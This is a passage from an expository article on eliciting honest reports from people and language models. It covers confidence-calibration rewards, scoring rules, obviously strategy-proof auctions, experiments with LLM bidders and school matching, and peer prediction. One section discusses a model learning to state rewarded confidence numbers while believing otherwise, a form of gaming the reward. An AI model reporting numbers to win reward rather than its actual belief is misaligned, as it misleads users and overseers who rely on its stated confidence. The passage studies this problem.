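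A safe reward does not guarantee good results either. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores meets all the theoretical conditions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33 percent with it, compared with 53 percent when only correctness was rewarded. Tan and colleagues also compared strictly proper rules that punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. An honest report earns the highest expected score under all these rules, yet models tended to be more confident under the rules that punish overconfidence less. The size of the penalty for a small misreport therefore still matters in training, as it did for the laboratory participants.

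### A belief or a habit of hedging

The reward compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was right, not with what the model believes. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of its answers to a certain kind of question but is right only 60 percent of the time. Training will reward it for writing 0.6. That number would be useful to a reader, but it would not be an honest report, because the model would have learned to write 0.6 while still being 90 percent sure.

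Research gives some reason to suspect that models state their confidence out of habit. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites findings that suggest models imitate the way people express confidence in the training text. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of model components that respond to the model's chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's output probabilities separate right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence does, and calls this a readout failure. On that view, the model has the relevant information but doesn't put it into words, and a confidence reward might teach it to do so.

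Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, changing the internal activity associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. If a belief is whatever guides a model's choices, a model stating its confidence seems to be reporting something like a belief, though a poorly informed one.

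Models trained with a confidence reward may differ from these. Damani and colleagues checked whether their model's confidences in incompatible answers to the same question added up to about 1, as coherent beliefs should. They did on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks the total was often more than 1, although the excess was smaller than for the model trained on correctness alone. In the mathematics runs, the written analyses of uncertainty were often generic and unconnected to particular steps of the solution.

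Much of the model's success on HotpotQA could come from a habit of stating low confidence whenever a needed paragraph is missing. A model with this habit would do well there without judging its own answer. When the habit and an honest report give the same number, they earn the same reward, like the policies of Barzdukas and colleagues. The halved error on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the model learned something more general than this cue, but the remaining error suggests that its confidence still depends partly on features of the training questions.

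## Ascending auctions, and language models as bidders

The scoring rules in the last two sections make honesty optimal, but an agent has to compare several cases to see why. Auctions are useful for studying this difficulty because two auctions can have the same winner, price and best strategy, while only one of them makes that strategy easy to recognise.

In the second-price auction from the first section, the winner pays the second-highest sealed bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps. At each step, every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good, and the last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Deciding to leave at $40 therefore has the same consequences as submitting a sealed bid of $40. Li recounts that William Vickrey, who proposed the sealed format to economists in 1961, used this equivalence to argue for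 truthful bidding. Bidders in the clock auction should clearly stay until the price reaches their value, he reasoned, so they should also bid that value in the sealed auction.

### One bidder's choices

The bidder from the first section values the object at $40. The table shows what this bidder would gain from each of three possible sealed bids, depending on the highest bid anyone else makes.

| Highest other bid | Bid $30 | Bid $40 | Bid $50 |
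|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $35 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $45 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $40 bid is never worse than the other two, but you can see this only by comparing the bids row by row. Someone who knows only each bid's possible outcomes will see that bidding $40 may gain nothing and bidding $50 may gain $20, which gives them no reason to prefer $40.

Now suppose the same bidder is in an ascending auction and the price has reached $30. Leaving gains nothing. If the bidder stays, planning to leave at $40, they either win at a price between $30 and $40 or gain nothing. The worst result of staying is as good as the best result of leaving, so the bidder doesn't have to consider what the others might do. Once the price reaches $41, leaving still gains nothing, while staying can win the object only at a loss.

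### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this contrast into a general definition. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Let u(s, o) be an agent's payoff from strategy s when the other agents act in way o. Strategy s* is dominant if, for every alternative s and every o,

u(s, o) ≤ u(s*, o).

The same o appears on both sides, which corresponds to comparing bids within a row of the table. Strategy s* is *obviously* dominant if, at every point where s and s* first choose different actions,

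max u(s, o) ≤ min u(s*, o),

where the maximum and the minimum each range over everything the others might do, given that play has reached that point. The best result of departing from s* must be no better than the worst result of following it, even if the two results arise from different behaviour by the others. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful play is obviously dominant for every agent. The clock auction passes this test and the sealed auction fails it.

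Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game that looks the same to a particular kind of limited reasoner. This reasoner knows every outcome a plan could lead to but can't match outcomes case by case. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to D. Going left leads to A or C, and going right leads to B or D, depending on what another player does. In one game, the other player's action makes the agent's options either A and B or C and D, so left is better in both cases. In a second game, the options are either A and D or C and B, so left is worse in the second case. The limited reasoner can't tell these two games apart and so can't be sure that left is best in the first one, which means left is dominant there but not obviously dominant.

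A second theorem concerns trust. A seller who reads a sealed bid of $50 could invent a rival bid of $49, and a bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less. Li shows that a designer can carry out a rule using only promises that each participant can check from their own observations if and only if the rule has an obviously strategy-proof version. The US communications regulator relied on this kind of simplicity in 2017, when it bought broadcast rights back from television stations at falling prices. As Li describes, the regulator's algorithms had to respect up to 2.7 million interference constraints. Most stations could not have checked the calculations, but a station could still see that it should stay in the auction while the offer was worth more to it than remaining on the air.

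Many useful rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. When the only question is who gets an object, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction, though each bidder may face a different price. The definition also assumes that agents can rely on their own future actions. Staying in at $30 is safe only if the bidder actually leaves at $40, so economists have proposed stricter criteria, such as k-step simplicity, for agents with short lookahead.

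### Human bidders

In a 1987 experiment that Li reports, the closing price equalled the second-highest value in 76 percent of ascending auctions but in no more than 20 percent of sealed ones. Participants in the sealed auctions still made large mistakes after 30 rounds. That experiment had only two groups of bidders in each format, so Li ran a larger one for the 2017 paper, with 18 groups of four students in each format. The instructions did not recommend a strategy. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value.

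| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large, because the winner of a standard auction could expect to earn only about $4 if everyone bid truthfully. In the surcharge auctions that followed, the winner had to outbid the runner-up by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that amount too. Almost no one could have seen this rule before, so the clock's advantage doesn't depend on people knowing the format from ordinary life.

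But obviousness may not be the main reason for the advantage. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a later experiment that added the clock's features one at a time. Bidding improved when people saw a rising price and when they learned that rivals had dropped out. Deciding step by step whether to stay, the feature that makes the strategy obvious, had no significant effect of its own. Bidders in Li's clock auctions could see how many others remained, which may account for part of the advantage.

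### A falling clock for probabilities

Danz and colleagues found that people misreport probabilities even when they know how a scoring rule pays, so it would be useful to have a method that makes honest reporting an obviously dominant strategy. Each row of Healy's price list offers a choice between $8 if an event happens and $8 with a stated chance. This list can be turned into a clock. The computer draws a hidden number between 0 and 100 percent, and the clock moves through the stated chances until it reaches that number or the participant leaves. Suppose the participant believes the event has a probability of 70 percent.

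Suppose first that the clock rises from zero. If it reaches the hidden number while the participant is still in, the participant gets the bet on the event. A participant who leaves earlier gets $8 with a chance equal to the hidden number. For someone who thinks the event is 70 percent likely, leaving at 70 percent is the dominant strategy, but it isn't obviously dominant. If they leave at 30 percent, the hidden number could turn out to be 100 percent, and they would get $8 for certain. If they wait until 70 percent, they could end up with the bet, which gives them only a 70 percent chance of $8. To see that leaving early is a mistake, they have to compare the two choices at each possible hidden number.

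Now suppose the clock falls from 100 percent and the outcomes are swapped. A participant who is still in when the clock reaches the hidden number wins $8 with that probability, and one who leaves earlier gets the bet on the event. At 90 percent, leaving gives a 70 percent chance of the prize. Staying until the clock shows 70 percent gives either a chance between 70 and 90 percent or the bet, so it can't be worse. At 60 percent, leaving still gives a 70 percent chance, and staying can't give more. The honest strategy is now obviously dominant.

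*Obvious belief elicitation* (Tsakas, 2019) proves that the rising mechanism, which Edi Karni proposed in 2009, has no obviously dominant strategy, while a falling version always has one. The result also holds for many people whose beliefs don't take the form of exact probabilities. However, the experimenter learns only approximately what the participant believes. The approximation can be as close as the experimenter likes, but on a clock that moves in steps, greater precision requires more choices from the participant. In the simple version above, if the clock reaches the hidden number first, the experimenter learns only that the belief is below that number.

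*Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* describes an experiment that compared Karni's own clock with a version in which people state their belief directly. With enough naive participants, the clock gave more accurate results, both because more people used the dominant strategy and because the clock cut off some naive responses before they entered the data. If this was the rising clock that Tsakas analysed, people benefited from it even though it has no obviously dominant strategy, much as human bidders seem to benefit from seeing a rising price.

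### Language models as bidders

Zhu and colleagues ran both auctions with language models as bidders. Their four main models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which date from 2024, and Gemma 3 27B, from 2025. These are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers wanted models that could follow the rules but still made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement.

Each auction had three bidders. The prompt gave each bidder a random value in whole dollars from 0 to 49 and asked for a short plan followed by an action. The clock rose in steps of 50 cents, and bidders did not learn when others left. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

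| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The models bid too little, whereas people in second-price auctions tend to bid too much. Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 away from the value, but errors that large mostly disappeared in the clock auction. The sealed-bid average understates Claude's errors because its high and low bids partly cancelled out. Its sealed bids missed the value by about $2 on average, whether high or low.

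The models couldn't see rivals leave, so this can't explain their improvement, though it might explain people's. But the models did see a price and only had to answer yes or no, and either of these might have helped without any reasoning about best and worst results.

Nobody paid the models or trained them on the outcome, so they also had nothing to gain or lose. Truthful bidding only required them to repeat the value given in the prompt. The experiment therefore measures how well models work out the best action under a rule they read about, but it can't show whether a model would report a belief of its own that it had some reason to hide.

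### Matching students to schools

Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance, a procedure that many school systems use to assign places. Each student submits a ranking and applies to the first school on it. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists until there are no more rejections. Ranking schools truthfully is a dominant strategy for the students.

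In the experiment, models played four students applying to four schools with one place each. The prompt listed the student's preferences in order, so a truthful model only had to copy them. The prompt also named the schools that most applicants favoured. The researchers counted the pairs of schools that each model put in the wrong order. The error rates were 5.8 percent for Claude, 7.6 percent for Gemini, 1.0 percent for GPT-4o and 2.6 percent for Gemma, an average of 4.2 percent.

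Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only for certain combinations of school priorities, so the researchers chose priorities of that kind. In this version, one student at a time says whether a particular school is their favourite among those remaining. A student who says yes gets the place immediately.

The recorded ranking error then fell to zero for all four models, but this figure is misleading because the software counted zero error for a student who got a place after one answer and so hadn't ranked any pair of schools. The researchers checked the individual answers and found 16 errors in 194 decisions for Claude (8.2 percent), 3 in 210 for Gemma, and none for the other two. In 13 of Claude's errors, it turned down its favourite school. According to the prompt printed in the paper, a school that a student declined would remain available. The procedure did not always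 guarantee this, so declining may have looked harmless. Errors per decision and errors per pair of schools are different measures, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the step-by-step version made the models more truthful.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several matching mechanisms with free negotiation between models. The mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than negotiation did. Under deferred acceptance and a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, the models reported their preferences truthfully far more often than people had in comparable experiments.

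Their truthfulness did not always follow the theory, though. Top trading cycles is a strategy-proof mechanism in which participants exchange what they hold around closed loops. It did not always produce more truthful reports than the efficiency-adjusted variant, which is not strategy-proof. Obviousness can't explain this, because a mechanism that isn't strategy-proof can't be obviously strategy-proof.

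### Explaining the rules in words

Replacing a sealed bid with a clock is not always practical, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding text to the prompt without changing the rules. One addition listed the possible outcomes, such as winning and paying the second-highest bid, or losing and paying nothing. Another explained why truthfulness is safe. For the auction, the explanation was that a bid determines whether a model wins, not what it pays. For the school match, the explanation was two sentences long and began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate". Other prompts included instructions to plan ahead or think about opponents. The table gives averages over the four models.

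| Added text | Auction: bid minus value | Schools: pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Possible outcomes | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Why truthfulness is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Plan for one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |
| Plan for two rejections | not tested | 5.1% |
| Predict what others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Predict what others expect of you | −$3.47 | 9.1% |

The short safety explanation almost eliminated errors in the school rankings. The auction evidence for the two helpful texts is weaker. Both effects were statistically significant as planned comparisons but narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts tested.

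Planning ahead hurt the models that had ranked schools best without it the most. The prompt about one rejection raised GPT-4o's error rate from 1.0 to 4.8 percent and Gemma's from 2.6 to 12.7 percent, while Claude and Gemini hardly changed. A truthful ranking is best whatever happens after a rejection, so working through the rounds can't improve it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the prompts led the models to second-guess their preferences, and that the models couldn't reason well enough to see that this was pointless. If so, a little more lookahead can make an agent less truthful, even though an agent that reasoned all the way through would go back to reporting truthfully.

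Thinking about opponents is unnecessary for the same reason, and it mostly made bidding worse, although Gemini was largely unaffected. One prompt about other bidders did seem to help, in which models were told that everyone was rational and asked whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would adopt. The average size of the bidding error fell from $3.16 to $2.13, perhaps because the question implied that such a strategy existed.

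A further prompt to consider the worst possible result of each bid barely changed the size of the models' average error ($3.24 before and $3.07 after), even though obvious dominance is defined by best and worst results. This may be because the worst result is zero for a bid of either $30 or $40, as the table of sealed bids shows. Considering worst cases therefore gives a bidder a reason to avoid bidding too much but not to avoid bidding too little, which was the models' usual mistake.

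### Better bids without better reasons

Zhu and colleagues also analysed the wording of about 14,000 plans that the models wrote before submitting sealed bids. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but not when they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o stated this plan 66 percent of the time when winners paid their own bid, 68 percent when they paid the second-highest, and 60 percent when they paid the third-highest.

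When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. But the reasons given in the plans did not improve when the bids did. The safety explanation reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point, and the share of plans that correctly described the payment rule fell slightly, from 3.9 to 2.8 percent. Laying out the possible outcomes reduced the error further, to $1.29, while mentions of the second-price rule stayed at about a third of plans.

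The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids did not detectably improve. A developer who judged these prompts by the models' explanations would have kept the worst-case prompt and dropped the safety explanation.

We can't tell from the plans whether the models understood more than they wrote. Half of the plans were 68 words or shorter, and a model could easily leave out a consideration that affected its bid. The researchers also classified the plans by keyword, and this classification agreed only moderately with the labels a separate language model gave to a sample of them.

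### Stronger models and unfamiliar wording

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' sealed bids were on average only three cents away from the value, so the helpful prompts could improve them very little. More than half of GPT-5's plans consisted mainly of a formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant, compared with at most 1.2 percent of plans from any of the older models.

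This skill could fail when the researchers reworded the rules without changing their meaning. One prompt described the payment as a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding exactly its value, but with this wording its average error rose to $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, mostly written in response to this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that bid is two thirds of the value.

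Strong models can also come close to truthful bidding without reaching it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed auctions with each of two models. One model bid exactly its value every time. The other did so in only 3.3 percent of trials, but its bids were usually close, and the object still always went to the bidder who valued it most. Such small misreports would matter more when someone asks a model for a probability, because the number itself needs to be right, while an auction can pick the right winner as long as the bids are in the right order.

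## Rules for agents that see only a few steps ahead

Obvious strategy-proofness assumes that agents can plan all their own later moves, so it counts even a forced win in chess as obvious. In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) propose stricter standards for agents that, at each turn, choose an action and plan at most k of their own later moves. A plan is k-step dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of choosing any other action now. These results cover everything the other agents might do and everything the agent itself might do after the planned moves. At its next turn, the agent may replace the plan.

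### One step ahead on a rising clock

Li illustrates the one-step case with a bidder who values the object at $40 while the price rises $1 at a time. At each price, the bidder compares leaving now with staying and planning to leave at the next price.

| Price now | Gain from leaving now | Gain from staying, with a plan to leave at the next price |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | $39 or $0 |
| $2 | $0 | $38 or $0 |
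| $39 | $0 | $1 or $0 |
| $40 | $0 | $0 |
| $41 | $0 | −$1 or $0 |

Up to $40, staying in the auction under this plan can't do worse than leaving, so the bidder stays and compares again at the next price. At $41, staying can only bring a loss, so the bidder leaves. By looking one step ahead at each price, the bidder acts just as it would with a complete plan.

The bidder abandons a plan at almost every step. At $1 they plan to leave at $2, but at $2 they stay. Pycia and Troyan don't consider this irrational, because the plan only has to show that staying is safe for now. But an agent that stuck to its first plan would leave at $2 and give up a possible gain. This might be a problem for language models that write plans before they act. Zhu and colleagues found that when a model's plan for a sealed auction included an amount, the model almost always bid that amount.

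The argument for staying fails if the bidder has no lookahead. A bidder at $1 who can't count on leaving later has to consider that they might stay until $60 and win at a loss of $20. Leaving isn't clearly right either, because staying might win the object for $1.

A designer also has less to explain to agents with limited lookahead. Pycia and Troyan prove that a plan that is k-step dominant in one game is still the best choice in any other game that looks the same to the agent over the moves it plans for. A one-step agent therefore needs to know only what could follow from its choices now and at its next move.

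### What each amount of lookahead allows

A mechanism simple enough for agents with short lookahead is also simple enough for agents with longer lookahead. The designer therefore has fewer mechanisms to choose from when agents plan fewer steps ahead. The table shows Pycia and Troyan's results for three cases.

| Moves planned ahead | Selling an object for money | Sharing out objects without money |
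|---|---|---|
| None | Posted prices, offered to one buyer after another | Agents choose in turn from a menu |
| One | Clock auctions | Also games in which passing never worsens the next offer |
| All | Clock auctions | All "millipede" games |

In a zero-step mechanism, each agent has at most one choice that affects its own result. For example, a buyer facing a posted price only has to compare the price with what the object is worth to them. But if a seller offers an object for $35 to someone who values it at $40, that person buys it, even if the next buyer in line values it at $45. When two or more bidders can each have any of at least three values, no zero-step mechanism can guarantee that the object goes to whoever values it most.

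Choosing in turn works well in the laboratory. In an experiment that Li reports, four players divided four goods. When they picked one at a time in random order, 93 percent of games ended as the theory predicts, compared with 64 percent when they submitted rankings that a computer processed in random order. Some economists attribute the difference to loss aversion rather than mistakes. Picking in turn also spares players from reasoning about hypothetical cases, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lookahead.

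One step of lookahead is enough for clock auctions. Planning further adds no new ways to sell a single object, but it does help when there is no money. Pycia and Troyan prove that without money, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is equivalent to a millipede game, in which agents take turns and each can either take something on offer and leave for good or pass and stay in.

Some millipede games are hard to play. In one example, two agents divide 100 objects, and the first agent is immediately offered its second favourite. Passing is obviously dominant, because the rules ensure that the agent will eventually get something at least as good. But the agent may have to turn down dozens of worse offers first, and an agent that looks one step ahead can't see that passing is safe. The one-step standard excludes such games by requiring that, after a pass, the agent's next turn offer either everything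 it could have taken before or everything that was still possible but not yet on offer.

### Agents that keep to their plans

Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, define k-step simplicity differently. They require the planned moves to belong to a single strategy that the agent keeps to, and the agent assumes the worst about its own choices after those moves. In their example, values run from $1 to $5, and a bidder who values the object at $4 looks one move ahead from a price of $2. The truthful strategy is to stay at $2 and $3. The bidder might later stay at $5 and lose $1, whereas leaving immediately loses nothing. The ascending auction therefore fails their one-step test.

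Pycia and Troyan's earlier theory and Ferraioli and Ventre's both assume the worst about moves beyond an agent's horizon, although Ferraioli and Ventre describe the agents in the earlier theory as optimistic about those moves. Only Pycia and Troyan let a bidder plan to leave at the next price and reconsider the plan later, so the plan leaves no later moves to worry about.

The two definitions can give very different results. Ferraioli and Ventre show that when each agent either gets something or doesn't, and money can change hands, a k-step mechanism can ask each agent at most k + 2 questions, and the last can have only a very limited effect on the agent's own result. Under their definition, a clock auction with fifty prices would therefore require agents to plan about 48 moves ahead, compared with one under the other definition. Which definition suits a language model may depend on the set-up.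 A model that receives each price as a fresh question can easily reconsider, while one that follows a plan it wrote at the start is closer to Ferraioli and Ventre's agent.

One-step simplicity may not improve results even for people. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024), pairs of participants divided 20 units, and each participant had an ideal amount. In one version, both stated their ideal amounts and a formula set the division. In another, which was one-step simple, the division started at 10 units each and moved one unit at a time until someone stopped it. Pairs reached the intended division about half the time in the first version and no more often in the step-by-step version.

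At individual decisions, participants in the step-by-step version followed the dominant strategy more often than participants in any other version. But they had several decisions to make and could make a mistake at each one. Mistakes were also less likely to change the outcome in the first version, because two misreports could still produce the intended division.

### An error bound for language models

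In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) argues that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can work for language models because they require only short lookahead. In Guo's model, an agent correctly evaluates everything up to k* moves ahead and may make mistakes beyond that. The agent also departs from the best strategy within those k* moves with probability at most ε. These two assumptions are in some tension, because an agent that evaluates everything within k* moves correctly should have no reason to depart from the best strategy there.

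Under Guo's theorem, a model in a mechanism suited to a lookahead of k* steps departs from honesty with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. The thesis sets k* at 2 and uses 500 games from GTBench, a set of game-theory tasks for language models. The first error term, ε₁, is how often the model departs from the best strategy when finding it takes at most two steps. The second, ε₂, is the probability that a change of prompt reverses the model's preferences during the mechanism.

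| Model | ε₁ | ε₂ | Total | Total with ε₂ at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.138 | 0.019 | 0.157 | 0.163 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.127 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.176 | 0.031 | 0.207 | 0.201 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.193 | 0.027 | 0.220 | 0.218 |

These models date from 2024 or before, and Guo expects the values to change with newer versions. The larger problem is that the bound mostly restates the measured error. The chance that at least one of two things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. To turn this into a guarantee, we have to assume that a model errs no more often in the mechanism than in the test games. Zhu and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since just rewording an auction made Claude Sonnet 5 bid far from its value.

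The bound doesn't show that simple rules reduce errors, because ε₁ comes from the test games and doesn't depend on which mechanism the designer then chooses. The measurements also don't establish that the models plan only two steps ahead, a figure Guo calls a conservative default.

It is also unclear what the error rate measures. The thesis calculates it as a share of games but describes GPT-4's total as roughly one wrong action in six. If each of ten decisions independently had a 0.157 probability of being wrong, the model would make at least one mistake 82 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty, since even good individual decisions may not produce a good overall result.

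The analysis of ε₂ is more substantial. Suppose changing the prompt shifts a model's valuation with standard deviation σ, and the honest action is better than the alternatives by at least δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a shift reverses the model's preference for the honest action is at most σ²/δ² at any one decision, and at most Tσ²/δ² over T decisions. A designer might estimate σ and δ before running the mechanism, provided that nobody can supply prompts designed to cause larger shifts.

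Guo's thesis assumes at most ten decisions and a ratio σ/δ of at most 0.05. This caps ε₂ at 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025, but the measured values for Llama and Mixtral are 0.031 and 0.027. The excess is only about three games in 500 for Llama and one for Mixtral, so it could be due to chance. Still, Guo presents the measured totals as the bounds under these assumptions, when the correct bounds are the formula's results, shown in the last column of the table. The guarantee for GPT-4 and Claude is therefore weaker than Guo claims, and Llama and Mixtral exceeded their bounds.

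### Millipede games with prices

Pycia and Troyan prove that millipede games are the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms without money. Agents in these games may need unlimited lookahead, as in the example with 100 objects. Whether a millipede game is one-step simple depends on how the offers change after a pass, not on the game's depth. For selling an object, Pycia and Troyan arrive at clock auctions instead of millipede games. Guo cites them for the claim that mechanisms for a lookahead of k correspond to millipede games of depth k, but they do not prove this.

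Guo's own construction uses money. It offers an agent a task at a price, and the agent accepts or rejects. Guo argues that accepting is obviously dominant because it never brings a loss. But an agent that rejects one offer might receive a better one later, so avoiding a loss isn't enough to make accepting obviously dominant. One line of the algorithm also reverses the comparison, requiring only that the best result of accepting be at least as good as the worst result of rejecting. A later line states it correctly.

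The price formula doesn't prevent losses either. The task is worth its full value times the agent's competence, a number between 0 and 1. The price is the full value times the runner-up's competence divided by the agent's. If the full value is $100, the agent's competence is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.5, the agent pays about $83 for a task worth $60 to it.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

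Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms partly because of a companion theorem about Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which extend the second-price auction to choices among any set of outcomes. Each agent reports how much it values every outcome, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Let x be the chosen outcome, and let y be the outcome that the mechanism would have chosen without agent i. The payment is

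pᵢ = (the others' total value for y) − (the others' total value for x).

With one object for sale, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Agent i's gain is its own value for x minus this payment, which equals

(everyone's total value for x) − (the others' total value for y).

The agent's report can't affect the last term. If the agent reports honestly, the mechanism maximises the first term using the agent's real values, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

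Guo claims that this breaks down for language models, because the same model may prefer outcome a to outcome b under one prompt and b to a under another. In the proof, the model reports the values it would have had under the other prompt, and Guo concludes that it can gain by doing so. However, the payment formula in the thesis has its two terms reversed, so the winner of an auction would receive the second-highest bid instead of paying it. A bidder who values the object at $40 and faces a rival bid of $45 gains nothing by bidding truthfully, but a bid of $50 would win the object and $45 in cash, a gain of $85. Because the bidder can gain by lying even when its preferences never change, the proof doesn't establish anything about the effect of prompts.

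The argument fails with the standard payment. Suppose the mechanism chooses a when the model reports honestly. Let D be how much more the model values a than b under its current prompt, and let A be how much more the others value a than b in total. If the model misreports to obtain b, it loses D in value and pays A more. This is worthwhile only if D + A is negative, but then b would have had the higher total value and the mechanism would have chosen it under honest reporting. Reporting its valuation under the current prompt therefore remains a dominant strategy for the model.

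It remains unsettled which valuation is the model's own. Guo's running example is an assistant that checks regulatory compliance for an institution, its regulators and its auditors. It values outcomes differently under each group's prompts. If the institution writes the prompt and bears the consequences, we can treat the institution as the agent. VCG payments then give it a reason to write a prompt that makes the model report the institution's real valuation. If the prompt doesn't represent anyone's interests, it is unclear what an honest report would be. Ren and colleagues faced a similar question about beliefs and used answers to neutral prompts as their baseline. But a model whose preferences come entirely from its prompt may have no neutral valuation.

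Agents whose preferences change during a mechanism pose a separate problem. Pycia and Troyan note that zero-step mechanisms also suit these agents. Each agent makes only one choice that affects its own result, so it can't undo that choice if its preferences later change.

### When agents plan further

Pycia and Troyan's guarantee still holds within a single mechanism when the agent plans better. A k-step dominant plan already allows for anything the agent might do later, so an agent that plans further ahead won't do better by departing from it. A clock auction that works for a one-step bidder also works for one that can plan the whole auction. By contrast, the honesty of Healy's participants under the linear scoring rule depended on their overlooking a profitable exaggeration.

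Li shows that in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group of agents can all gain by departing from honesty together. This guarantee covers only the mechanism that the designer analysed, and it may not hold across several auctions. Suppose two bidders meet in one auction today and another tomorrow. The first values today's object at $40 and tomorrow's at $35, and the second has the opposite values. If both bid truthfully, each wins once at $35 and gains $5. If each drops out immediately on the day the other has the higher value, each wins once for almost nothing and gains nearly $40.

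Bidders that plan across both auctions may have a reason to take turns like this if each expects the other to return the favour, but bidders that look no further than the current auction do not. A designer who uses clock auctions for repeated sales may therefore be relying on the bidders' short lookahead, even though each auction is obviously strategy-proof on its own.

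## Scoring models by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction scores an agent's report by how well it helps to predict other agents' reports, so it doesn't require a known correct answer. The programmer with the unchecked code could use it by putting the same question to several models. Scoring rules require an outcome to compare with the report, and auctions require bidders who want what is on sale, but the programmer has neither.

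### Why paying for agreement isn't enough

The simplest way to use several answers is to reward agents that agree. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) shows how this can punish honesty. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85 percent of its buyers and a bad one satisfies 45 percent. A dissatisfied buyer suspects that the product is bad, but she still thinks the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of being satisfied. If she earns points for matching the next buyer's report, she does better by claiming to be satisfied.

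In their alternative, a central operator turns each report into a prediction about another buyer and scores it with a strictly proper scoring rule. A report of "dissatisfied" becomes a 54 percent chance that the other buyer is satisfied, and "satisfied" becomes 71 percent. A dissatisfied buyer also believes the chance is 54 percent, so honesty gives her the better expected score (−0.69 against −0.75 under the logarithmic rule). She doesn't have to calculate any of this herself, as long as she trusts the operator's arithmetic and believes that the other buyer will be honest.

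Because she has to believe this about the other buyer, honesty is a Nash equilibrium here and not a dominant strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The operator also has to know the relevant probabilities, and the buyers have to accept them. If a buyer has heard rumours about the product that the operator hasn't heard, she may distort her report to move the operator's prediction closer to her own. Miller and colleagues suggest also asking buyers for these beliefs, preferably before they try the product.

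Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, does not require the operator to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the scoring favours answers that are more common than people predicted. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise these invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

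### A source, a target and an expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, predicts the answer of one participant, the target. It does this once without help and once after seeing the answer of another participant, the source. The source's reward is

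log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

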